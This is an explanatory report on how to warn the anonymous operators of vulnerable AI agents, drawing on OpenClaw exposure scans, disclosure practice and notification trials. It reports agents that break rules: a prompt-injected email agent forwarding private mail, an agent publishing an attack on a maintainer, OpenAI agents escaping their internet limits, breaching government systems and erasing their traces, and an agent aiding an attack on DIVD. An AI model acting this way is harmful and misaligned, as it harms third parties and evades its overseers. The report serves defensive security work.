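# Who Is Told When an AI Agent with an Unknown Operator Is Found Vulnerable

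## What does vulnerability disclosure assume about who is responsible?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way to handle security weaknesses that outsiders find in software. Someone who finds a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can exploit to violate a system's security, reports it privately to the people who can fix it and publishes the details after they have had time to do so. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such reports since 1988.

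Vulnerability disclosure developed for products that have makers. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code, with some independence. It often has no single maker. One company supplies the model, volunteers may write the software that connects it to its tools, and another company rents out the server. The operator, the person or organisation that combines these and runs the agent, may have left no name. Someone who sees such an agent go wrong has to work out which of these parties can do something about it and whether they can be reached.

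### From report to publication

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) contrasts coordinated disclosure with full disclosure, in which the finder tells the public everything at once. Many people fear that attackers will then use the information before anyone has a defence. Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report and a delay, but still ends in publication because everyone affected needs to know eventually.

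CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes an ideal case in which the finder identifies the vendor, the maker or maintainer of the product, and sends it a report. The vendor checks the report and quickly acknowledges it, then tells the finder what the patch, or repair, will be and when it will come out. The finder agrees to publish on the same day and may test the patch before then. Towards the end, each side drafts a security advisory, a public notice of the problem and its remedy, and shows it to the other. The vendor may give the patch to some customers early. Both sides publish on the agreed date. A record then appears in CVE, the public system that gives each recorded software vulnerability a unique identifier, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds information such as a severity score.

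*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) gives vendors current advice on their half of this exchange. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The agencies suggest acknowledging a report within, for example, two to three business days, and posting a file called security.txt on the company's website to tell finders where to write. They also recommend a "safe harbor" clause, a promise not to take legal action against finders who follow the company's policy in good faith.

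The advice is for "suppliers", which the CVE glossary defines as those who make, maintain or offer a product. The definition assumes that the same party usually has both the duty to investigate reported weaknesses and the ability to fix them. An anonymous operator has usually published no policy, contact file or safe harbor, so a finder who tests that operator's agent does so without permission.

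When the exchange breaks down, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can help by passing reports between finders and the parties affected. CERT/CC offers to step in when a vendor is unreachable, when the finder and vendor disagree about whether the problem is real, or when the finder cannot tell who is affected. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* also lists validating reports, ranking them, and developing advice and workarounds among a coordinator's tasks. But coordinators do not normally write the patch, and they still need somebody to send the report to.

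The people who run the software, whom CERT/CC calls deployers, get involved late, when they receive the advisory and install the fix. A finder may also tell them directly, but CERT/CC treats this as optional, and for ordinary software it usually is. Nobody needs a list of deployers, because a public advisory is open to all of them, whether or not anyone knows who they are. This process depends on the vendor producing a fix. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* assumes that the vendor is usually the party best suited to correct a vulnerability at its origin. With agents, that assumption holds for only some faults.

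### The layers of a deployed agent

Suppose an agent handles email at an address that doesn't identify anyone. It runs on open-source software on a rented server and sends the text of each message to a commercial model, which returns the next action to take. A finder discovers that a message containing text invisible to human readers makes the agent forward private mail to an outsider.

In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a model reads, and the model treats the text as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

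SQL injection exploits a similar confusion in older software. An attacker types database commands into, for example, a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with queries that keep commands separate from data. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix, because a model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between them. Training and careful marking of outside text make an attack less likely to work, but they may never rule it out. The better protection is therefore to limit what the agent can do once an attack has worked. While an agent is processing a stranger's email, it should have no more power than its designer would give the stranger.

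On that view, two things went wrong in the email agent, and different parties control them. The model acted on the hidden text, and nothing stopped the agent from forwarding mail as a result.

| Layer | Who controls it | What that party can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model provider | The model's tendency to act on hidden text, by retraining or filtering, though not with certainty |
| Framework, the software that connects the model to its tools and memory | The framework maintainer | Defects in the code; unsafe default settings |
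| Tools, such as the email connection | Whoever makes each tool | Defects in that tool |
| Settings | The operator | Which tools the agent may use, and which actions need a person's approval |
| Server | The hosting company owns the machine; the operator manages the software on it | The hosting company can pass on a message or disconnect the machine, but does not normally change the agent's settings |
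| Operator | The person or organisation itself | Anything particular to this agent: installing updates, changing the model, withdrawing passwords, switching it off |

How vulnerable an agent is depends largely on the settings its operator chooses. *Prompt injection*, a documentation page for the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, advises operators to have a separate agent with few or no tools read untrusted mail and pass on only a summary. OpenClaw's Gmail connection keeps each message in its own conversation, but the agent that reads the message retains its permissions unless the operator restricts them. Sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands to an isolated part of the machine, is off until the operator turns it on.

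The choice of model also affects the risk. OpenClaw's maintainers cite a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios, in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken both. The contest counted an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so the figures leave out harmful actions that the agent didn't hide. Even a 0.5% success rate is a concern for an inbox that anyone can write to as often as they like. The maintainers add that published success rates against leading defences exceed 80% once human attackers adapt to them. An operator could reduce the risk by switching models, and a provider could reduce it for every customer by improving its model, but neither could guarantee that the email agent would never forward the wrong message.

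### Product, instance or model behaviour

Whether a fault has an obvious owner depends on where it lies. CERT/CC's *Products and Instances* distinguishes a product, such as Windows 11, from an instance, such as a particular server running Windows 11. For agents, an instance is one running copy with its own settings, credentials and operator.

Flaws in a shared product suit the disclosure process well. OpenClaw had one in the guard that is supposed to stop a model from making unsafe changes to the agent's configuration. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, the guard relied on a hand-maintained list of protected settings, which fell behind as the software gained new ones. A prompt-injected model with access to an owner-only tool could then make lasting changes to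 sensitive settings, including some that affect how the agent runs commands. An operator could perhaps have withdrawn the tool on one machine, but the maintainers could correct the guard for everyone, and a finder can reach them through their public project.

Open-source maintainers can take part in coordinated disclosure without a company behind them. Those who follow OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* set up a channel for reports, a private place to develop patches and an embargo list of parties who are told before the public. An anonymous operator will not be on that list but can read the advisory on the day it appears. The operator may still be slow to install the fix. In the mobile phone example in CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*, each additional step between the party that fixes the code and the owner of the device makes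 a timely fix less likely. A timely fix is also less likely for an agent whose operator set it up months ago and no longer reads the project's announcements.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the fault is in one instance. If an operator gives sound software careless permissions, then by CERT/CC's reasoning the instance has a vulnerability but the product does not. CERT/CC uses coordinated disclosure to repair products and leaves finding and fixing vulnerable instances to vulnerability management, which in practice an organisation carries out on systems it knows it owns. Neither activity fits the case of an outsider who finds a stranger's badly configured agent very well.

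Reporting such an instance to the framework's maintainers may achieve nothing. OpenClaw's security policy puts exposure to the public internet out of scope, along with any use that the documentation advises against. This is partly reasonable, because the maintainers cannot log in to someone else's server and change the settings. But the line between their responsibility and the operator's is less clear than the policy implies. The maintainers chose to leave sandboxing off by default, and OpenClaw lets agents message one another unless the operator configures it otherwise. If thousands of operators leave the same unsafe default in place, it is hard to treat each case as that operator's mistake alone. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses that come from "configuration or design decisions" as well as from defects in code. A finder who can show that the default is the cause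 therefore has grounds to report it to the maintainers, though the operator of the email agent would still be unaware of it.

The remaining possibility is that the fault lies in how the model behaves. CERT/CC met a version of this problem when it issued a notice about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Any classifier trained by gradient descent, a standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, was open to inputs designed to make it answer wrongly. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* asks whom the organization should have contacted. The inventors of gradient descent had not deployed the vulnerable systems, and a new paper from them would not have repaired any. The developers who had used the method were the better choice, but nobody had a list of them, and an outsider often cannot tell whether a product contains such a model. CERT/CC concludes that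 a process built around the vendor may not suit at least some problems of this kind.

A commercial language model at least has a provider that can be identified and contacted, but it is less clear what the provider should do with a report. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, prefer the word "flaw" because many problems with models fall outside the usual definition of a vulnerability. They point out that people expect models to make some mistakes. A spam filter's makers learn very little from one message that gets through, but a repeatable way to get past the filter is worth reporting. By that standard, the finder ought to show that the email agent forwards mail reliably and not just once. Yet each repetition on a stranger's live agent could expose more of the stranger's mail.

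A repair may also mean retraining the model, and only the provider can retrain a closed commercial model. Many more parties might want a warning. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe flaws that affect many AI systems at once. They note that recipients of a report do not share it by default, so the finder has to write to each affected party separately. Developers told them that one model reaches its users through many products and services, and that an effective repair requires knowing the model's name, its version and the route of access. Someone who has only seen an agent misbehave through an email address may know none of these. Whether such a flaw can receive a CVE identifier is disputed.

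### Who could receive the report

The finder sees only that the email agent sends out private mail, which could fit any of these cases. The framework may have failed to mark the incoming message as untrusted, the operator may have allowed forwarding without approval, or the model may be unusually likely to act on hidden text. More than one of these may be true. One version of OpenClaw's policy, for instance, excludes prompt injection attacks. Another accepts reports of them only if the finder shows that the attack also got past a boundary such as a sandbox or an access rule. To show this, the finder would have to reproduce the attack on a private copy, which requires knowing what software the agent runs.

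The possible recipients are these:

- The framework maintainer, who can correct a defect or a bad default for all users but cannot alter this agent's settings.
- The maker of the email tool, if the fault is there, and the company that provides the mailbox, which may be able to contact or suspend the account holder.
- The hosting company, through its abuse contact, the address it publishes for reports about machines on its network.
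- The model provider, which can work on the model's behaviour and may be able to tell which customer's account the agent uses.
- A coordinator such as CERT/CC, which can help find the others.
- The people whose private messages are in the inbox. They cannot repair anything, but they can stop writing to it.
- The public, including other operators with the same arrangement and anyone who would like to exploit it.

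That leaves the operator, who could restrict forwarding the same day without affecting anyone else's agent. The finder can write to the operator at the agent's address, but the agent reads that mail and may file the warning, answer it politely or summarise it badly before any person sees it. If the warning quotes the hidden text to explain the problem, the agent may act on that text again.

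## What can a finder learn about who runs an agent?

A finder who wants to warn the operator without the agent reading the warning first usually has to work out who the operator is. The evidence includes the network address the agent connects from, a domain name or certificate, the way the agent describes itself to websites, its account names, the messages it writes and, sometimes, a password or key left in the open. In the cases that researchers and journalists documented in 2026, this evidence usually led to a hosting company or a piece of software, and seldom to a person.

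### Addresses, domains and certificates

Public registries list the network that holds each IP address and an abuse contact for it, so a finder who has the agent's address can look up the network in a few seconds. If the agent runs on a rented server, though, the network belongs to the hosting company, and only that company's records connect the address to a customer.

Most OpenClaw agents that outsiders can see run on rented servers. In *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), the security company Hunt.io looked up 2,500 addresses where OpenClaw's control page was open to the internet. Hosting and cloud companies held 98.6% of them, led by DigitalOcean with 35.2%, Alibaba with 26.4% and Tencent with 12.3%. Only 20 addresses were on the networks of internet service providers and 16 on business connections. A hosting company may forward a warning, but the finder won't normally learn the customer's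 name.

The security company Bitsight tried to learn more by matching addresses to organisations. Cruz reports in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that the largest group of instances was in the technology sector, which includes hosting companies. But some were on the networks of healthcare, finance, insurance and government bodies, where the address is a much better clue. The organisation may be the operator, or an employee may have installed the agent without telling anyone, and in either case the organisation's security team can probably find the machine.

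Sometimes the finder does not have the agent's network address. If the email agent in the earlier example sends its mail through a commercial mailbox, its message headers will usually show the mailbox company's servers, not the server where the agent runs.

Every domain name has a registrant, but public registration records often leave out the registrant's name, and some people choose domains to deceive. According to a report that Cruz quotes, lookalike domains and a copy of the project's code repository appeared within days of one of OpenClaw's name changes. A finder who wrote to the contact address on such a site could give an attacker the details of a vulnerability.

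Certificates, which browsers use to encrypt a connection and check that they have reached the right site, rarely help either. The most common kind confirms only that the holder controls the domain. Anyone can also make a certificate without an outside authority, and Hunt.io found many OpenClaw servers with certificates of this kind that gave the organisation's name as, for example, "Clawdbot", a former name of the software. That name helps a researcher find more copies of OpenClaw but doesn't identify who runs them.

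### Counting OpenClaw instances

These clues are good enough to count agents, as several security companies did in early 2026. OpenClaw's control page has a distinctive title, which changed with the project's name, from Clawdbot to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw three days later. By default the page is on port 18789, a numbered channel on the machine. Companies that scan the whole internet can search for the title or the port.

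Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports a search by page title. SecurityScorecard's figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, which does not describe how the company found the instances.

| Count | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January 2026 | Page titles with either of the two older names | 21,639 instances |
| Hunt.io | Published 3 February 2026 | Page titles with any of the three names | About 17,500 instances |
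| Bitsight (Cruz) | 27 January to 8 February 2026 | Daily scans of port 18789, added up | Over 30,000 distinct instances |
| SecurityScorecard (Infosecurity Magazine) | After the change of name to OpenClaw | Not described | 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, and rising |

The counts differ partly because they were made at different times. Censys saw the number grow from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Bitsight's figure is also cumulative, so it includes instances that have since been deleted, whereas a single day's scan includes only those running that day. But Bitsight scanned only the default port, and just 47.3% of the instances Hunt.io found were on that port. Most of the others were on the two standard web ports, often because the operator had put another web server in front of OpenClaw.

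Hunt.io found fewer instances than Censys had three days earlier, even though its search covered one more name. Growth cannot explain that difference, but the two companies' scans probably reach different parts of the internet. The count also depends on the unit. SecurityScorecard found about 1.4 instances per address, so the same scan could be reported as 40,000 instances or 29,000 addresses.

All of these counts leave out agents behind a tunnel, a service that relays traffic so that visitors never connect directly to the operator's machine. The data therefore misses operators who took more care. Censys says that many operators reportedly use Cloudflare's tunnel, and that nobody has published reliable figures on its use. It suspects that the omission distorts its own finding that at least 30% of instances were on Alibaba's cloud.

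None of the totals shows how many operators there are. One person may run several instances, and a company may run one for all its staff. Some instances may be decoys. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on the default port to see who was scanning. The first probes arrived within minutes, so attackers can use the same clues as finders.

The operator's location is just as uncertain. Of the 2,500 addresses that Hunt.io looked up, 891 were in the United States, mainly because DigitalOcean has data centres in Santa Clara, California, and Clifton, New Jersey. These lookups locate the server, so an operator in Lisbon who rented one in Santa Clara would be counted in the United States. Censys ranked the United States first and China second, while SecurityScorecard ranked them in the reverse order. Cruz and colleagues found that a widely circulated world map of OpenClaw instances from the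 first days was actually a map of terrorist incidents from 1970 to 2015.

An exposed instance may not be vulnerable. Most of those that Censys found asked for a token, a secret string that works like a password, before showing anything. But a token may not protect much, because OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as one when Cruz tried it on Bitsight's own copy. SecurityScorecard judged that 63% of the instances it found were vulnerable and said that attackers could run their own commands on 12,812 instances, about a third of the total. For nearly all of these, a finder would know the address and the name of the software but not whom to contact.

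### A flaw fixed in the software but not on every machine

CVE-2026-25253 is an example of a flaw in software that has reachable maintainers but does not require its users to identify themselves. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), researchers at DepthFirst discovered the flaw in late January 2026. OpenClaw's control page let a link set the address of the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that passes commands to the agent. The page then connected to that address and sent the user's stored token, without checking where the request had come from. An attacker who got somebody to click on a malicious link could use the token to connect to the victim's own gateway, switch off its safety controls and run commands on the machine.

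The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.1.29, and the news site SecurityWeek made it public on 3 February. So a fix was available before most attackers could have heard of the problem, and nobody needed to identify any of the operators.

Many operators did not install the fix right away. Hunt.io published its count on the day the flaw became public, and 68.9% of the instances in it still had the title "Clawdbot Control", a name the project had dropped before it released the fixed version. Cruz saw the name on the control page change along with the project's code, so the title is a fair guide to the installed version. Roughly 12,000 of Hunt.io's instances therefore probably lacked the fix, and some of the 22.3% with the Moltbot name must have lacked it too.

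This inference is safer than Hunt.io's statement that every instance it found was vulnerable. Hunt.io describes an export function that gave stored keys to anyone who requested them, which is a different fault from the one in the Toronto notice. It also treats the three names as separate versions of the software rather than successive names for one project.

Cruz also found that the number of Moltbot instances kept rising after the project became OpenClaw, and could not explain why people were still installing the old version. Those older versions could run without a password or token.

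The flaw also affected machines that no scan could find. Many operators set OpenClaw to accept connections only from the computer it runs on. This setting is normally the safe choice, but it did not stop this attack because the victim's own browser made the outgoing connection. A finder with a complete list of exposed instances would have missed some of the people at risk. Installing the update was not always enough. The University of Toronto told anyone who had visited untrusted sites with an older version to also replace their tokens and other credentials, which only the operator can do.

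### Exposed keys and private messages

An instance open to the internet can contain much better evidence of who owns it than its address does. Okta's *Agents run amok* describes how the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find OpenClaw control panels that their operators had exposed through misconfigured servers. The panels contained API keys, the secret strings that identify a customer to an online service, along with whole conversation histories, private messages and attached files, and this material would very often include a name.

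To find the name, however, the finder has to read a stranger's private messages without permission. Using an exposed key to log in to another service would intrude further. Cruz was cautious and used Bitsight's own copy of OpenClaw, rather than other people's instances, to show how an agent could be made to reveal its keys. A leaked key also has a less intrusive use, because the company that issued it can look up the account, although the finder cannot.

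Even then the account may belong to the wrong person. Fortune (2026) describes a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University where agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The requests left the agents' queries for FBI crime data, and one user's access key, in a log that anyone could read. A source told Fortune that almost anyone could get such keys and that some holders did not guard them well. The key's owner might have been running the agents, or might equally have been careless with a key that the agents then picked up. In the second case, a warning about the agents would reach somebody who knew nothing about them.

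### Agents that expose no server

Scans find agents that accept connections from outside. An agent on a laptop can read email, browse the web and post messages without accepting any. Its address appears only in the logs of the services it visits, so a website's administrator may have the address when an outside researcher does not.

For *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, researchers at the security company Zenity posted content on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that led agents reading it to send the researchers a harmless request. In under a week they recorded over 1,000 agent endpoints in more than 70 countries, with an address and approximate location for each. If an agent was on a home connection, the internet provider could match the address to a subscriber but would not normally tell a stranger who it was. The method also depends on strangers' agents acting on text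 they should not trust, which is the weakness a finder would be trying to report.

Websites have another clue in the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself when it requests a page. The string is easy to fake because a program's developer can set it to anything. A site can check it if the developer of the genuine agent publishes the IP addresses that agent connects from.

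*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only seven had developers who published both stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges, and only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests so that a website could verify where they came from. Gizmodo reported that 21 of the 30 did not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they were AI. Some were built to get past anti-bot protections and imitate human browsing. There are no established standards for how agents should behave on the web, according to the project's website, MIT's *The AI Agent Index*.

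The Index relies on public documents and correspondence, and only four of the developers sent substantive comments. It did not test the agents, so some may identify themselves in ways that nobody has documented. But the sample probably makes the general situation look better than it is, because it includes only agents that came from a large or significant developer or attracted substantial public interest. Somebody who assembles an agent at home has less reason to publish an address range, and may not know how.

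Even from an accurate string, such as "ChatGPT Agent", a website learns only which company to complain to. The person who gave the agent its task could be any of that company's customers.

### An account without a known owner

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, rejected the change. The AI agent running the account then published an 1,100-word attack on him. Nobody knew whose agent it was, so Shambaugh had the same difficulty as a finder, although the case didn't involve a vulnerability.

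The account's profile gave a clue to what software the agent ran on, but not to who owned it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed its crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which fit OpenClaw's crustacean theme, and the agent did turn out to be running on OpenClaw. A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced the profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943.

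Shambaugh then looked at when the agent had been active. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes 59 hours in which it worked at regular intervals, day and night, and published the attack about eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting without supervision at the time. He also plotted its working hours, which can sometimes suggest a person's time zone. But the agent spent much of its time replying to other people, so he concluded that the result mostly reflected when Americans were online.

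The agent's own statements were even less helpful. In one comment, it named its deployer as "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", its own account name. Shambaugh advised readers not to rely much on that claim and called the agent "untraceable".

He had more success with a public appeal. He asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they liked, and to prove that it was theirs by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This method is a good idea for vulnerability reports too. The finder does not need the operator's name, only a way to reach whoever controls the agent and some assurance that the person who replies is not an impostor. An impostor would receive the details of an unfixed vulnerability.

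The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. This setup would have made the agent very hard for outsiders to trace. The operator had left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared.

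A finder cannot count on an appeal working so well. Shambaugh's story was in the news, and the operator was following it. Few people would hear about an ordinary agent with bad settings, and one of them might want to exploit it.

### Tracing agents by what they do

An agent's messages are easy to fake. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular X posts about Moltbook were not genuine, including one in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. A message is better evidence when it is consistent with a large body of other activity and the supposed operator confirms it.

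That happened with a group of agents in 2026. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages that agents posted to DSEwiki, a German site, over six weeks. The agents used 3,700 names, which might have made them look unconnected, but they identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI later publicly confirmed that the activity was its own.

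Once there was a confirmed case, researchers could compare other activity with it. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation Transluce on 23 September, examines public records of a service that opens web addresses for users and checks them for threats. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their own internet access, and some had tried to break into three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers saw no sign that these attempts succeeded.

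They linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to OpenAI's agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched those of the wiki group. They could not make the same direct link for the New Mexico attempt, although its agents used the same service only days earlier. This distinction is sensible, and it shows how much the method depends on a confirmed case for comparison. A single agent belonging to a private individual would have no such group to match.

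An IP address is even less reliable when agents use go-between services. A website that received one of these requests would see the scanning service's address in its logs and could easily blame the wrong organisation. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents also sent requests through a Portuguese web archive. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security studied activity by OpenAI's agents at 55 websites and found evidence that the agents had also tried to erase records of what they did. The researchers could trace the agents largely because some of the go-between services kept public records, and would have had much less evidence if those logs had been private.

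On the day of Transluce's first report, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had broken into government systems. One breach, on 18 June, involved a portal run by Services Australia. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal OpenAI exercise. The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reports that it reached non-public data, but not individuals' medical records.

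OpenAI, not Australian investigators tracing the traffic, seems to have identified the operator in this case. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged it should have notified the government promptly after discovering the breaches. OpenAI was both the model provider and the operator, so it did not have to ask another company who ran the agents. Australian officials still heard nothing for almost three months after the breaches.

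## Can an unknown operator be warned through networks and hosting companies?

A finder who has an agent's IP address can ask the company responsible for that address to warn its customer, which the company can do without revealing the customer's name. Between 2014 and 2021, researchers tested such warnings on several hundred thousand vulnerable machines and websites. The warnings usually led to some extra repairs, but in most trials the majority of owners did not fix the problem, often because nobody had read the message. The highest repair rate came from an internet provider that restricted its customers' connections until they responded.

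### From an address to a customer

The abuse contact for an IP address comes from one of the five regional registries that allocate the addresses. RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, checks at least once a year that the abuse addresses in its records work, but the check can't show whether anyone reads the mail.

Abuse desks mostly deal with machines that are already doing harm, such as sending spam or attacking other networks. An agent with carelessly set permissions may not have harmed anyone yet, and the employee who opens the report may not see which rule the customer has broken. The person reporting it therefore has to explain what could happen and what the customer should change.

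It also needs the exact time of the observation, because home internet providers often move an address from one customer to another and may otherwise warn the wrong household. Some providers put many customers behind a single address, and they need the port number as well. A rented server usually keeps its address for longer, but the hosting company's customer may be a reseller, who then has to pass the warning on to whoever is renting the machine.

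The hosting company will probably email the customer. If the operator of the email agent in the earlier example signed up with the address that the agent manages, the agent will read this warning first too. A phone call would avoid this problem, and so would a notice in the control panel where the customer pays for and restarts the server.

Hosting companies can also disconnect a server. This protects the people whose mail is at risk, but it stops everything else on the machine, and someone could use a false report to take another person's service offline. A company therefore has good reason to ask for evidence first.

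### Response teams and bulk notifiers

A researcher who scans the internet may have thousands of addresses to report across hundreds of networks, too many to handle one by one. Most countries have a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which can pass reports on to networks within its borders. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation, scans the whole internet daily and sends its results to these national teams and directly to network owners. In 2024, it sent reports to 201 national teams and more than 9,000 subscribing organisations.

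The reports are free, but a network owner has to subscribe to get them, according to Shadowserver's *Network Reporting*. Someone running an agent on one rented server has probably never heard of the service. The warning reaches that person only if the hosting company or national team subscribes and forwards it.

A notice's contents depend on what a scan can detect from outside. Shadowserver's *Vulnerable HTTP Report* (2021, last updated November 2026) lists addresses, each tagged with the suspected problem. It focuses on flaws that let an outsider run commands without logging in, and advises recipients to look for signs that an attacker has already done so. Some checks rely only on the software's version or build date, which Shadowserver acknowledges can produce false alarms. Such a check could find an outdated copy of the agent OpenClaw, but it would miss an up-to-date one whose operator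 lets it forward private mail without approval.

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) does similar work with volunteers. Its response team, DIVD CSIRT, scans for vulnerable systems worldwide and reports them "to the people who can fix them". Two of its 2026 cases concern Salesforce and Mendix customers whose applications exposed sensitive data because of misconfiguration or faulty access rules. These cases are useful for thinking about agents because the weaknesses were in individual installations, which ordinary coordinated disclosure tends to leave to their owners. The work can be slow. One case about vulnerabilities in solar energy equipment stayed open for 841 days, and a programme to notify victims of malware took 799.

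In September 2026, attackers targeted DIVD itself through two previously unknown flaws in its helpdesk software, according to *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026). DIVD concluded that an AI agent had taken part, partly because the attackers' scripts contained notes in which the agent justified its actions. The attackers obtained volunteers' DIVD email addresses and possibly their contact details, which makes the volunteers easier to impersonate. This gives a stranger who receives an unexpected message from DIVD about a vulnerable agent another reason to doubt it.

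### Notices about agents and model servers in 2025 and 2026

The number of possible recipients is growing quickly. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reports that AI-related infrastructure exposed on the internet grew 63% in nine months.

The clearest example of notices about agents going to specific recipients is a service run by Shadowserver. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily scans for 15 programs that let AI agents search for weaknesses in other systems and break into them. The scan on 23 November found about 4,200 exposed instances, nearly half of them in Asia and over a third in North America. On most days, ARTEX accounted for around 70% of the instances. Network owners who subscribe get the individual addresses, while the public sees only totals by country.

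These notices go out in a report that is mainly an inventory. Shadowserver's *Device Identification Report* (2021) has the lowest rating, "INFO", and does not assess whether anything on the list is vulnerable, so a busy hosting company could easily put it off. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* does recommend that a network owner who finds one of these programs check whether anyone approved it. If so, the owner should restrict access to it and keep it updated. If not, the owner should isolate the machine and investigate.

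The advice is addressed to the network owner because the operator may be a criminal. Security teams also use these programs to test their own systems, and the scans don't show which kind of operator is running one. Between 9 and 23 November, more than 80 addresses running these programs sent traffic to decoy machines that Shadowserver maintains to attract attackers. That is a small fraction of the 4,200, although an instance could attack other targets without touching a decoy. A finder should normally contact the network owner first, because warning an attacker that the control panel is insecure would help the attacker.

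Nobody seems to have published what share of these notices led to repairs, and the daily totals are a poor substitute. Instances of PentAGI, one of the 15 programs, fell from over 400 on 17 November to below 200 within the week, perhaps partly because some owners acted on a warning. But instances of another program, PentestCode, tripled on a single day, which suggests that people often start and stop these systems. Separating the effect of the warnings from this turnover would require a comparison with similar owners who received no notice.

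Most of the evidence about OpenClaw concerns public warnings. Techzine reports that Belgium's national cybersecurity centre issued one about the software's critical vulnerabilities. An operator who follows security news could have acted on it, but so could any operator who read the maintainers' own advisory. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* suggests that hosting companies' abuse departments could notify the affected customers, but does not report that any did. The suggestion is sensible because nearly all the instances in the paper's sample were on such companies' networks. None of the 20 most recent cases that DIVD CSIRT listed in late November 2026 was about exposed agents or model servers.

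The operator of an Ollama server is even harder to trace, because Ollama runs AI models on the user's own computer and there is no model provider with a customer account to look up. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a study done with Censys, mapped Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. SecurityWeek quotes its conclusion that this infrastructure is "only partially attributable". Some of the servers were on home and telecom networks, so a warning would have to go through the internet provider.

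### What the notification experiments found

Researchers have studied the same difficulty with other kinds of machine. The first large trial followed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which many servers use to encrypt connections. Attackers could use the flaw to read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and keys. Three weeks after the flaw became public, Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned for still-vulnerable servers and looked up the abuse contacts for those servers' networks. They wrote to a random half of the contacts at once and to the rest more than a week later, so the second half served as a control group until then. The trial covered about 150,000 machines.

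Li and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, tested whom to warn and what to say. Their sample included industrial control systems open to the internet, servers with apparent gaps in their firewalls, and machines that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. They sent warnings to the networks' own contacts, to national response teams or to the American team, US-CERT, and compared short messages with detailed ones. Writing directly to the network's contact with the full details in the message worked best, and it led to significantly more repairs than no warning. But most of the contacts took no action, many of those who did act fixed only part of the problem, and reminders made no difference.

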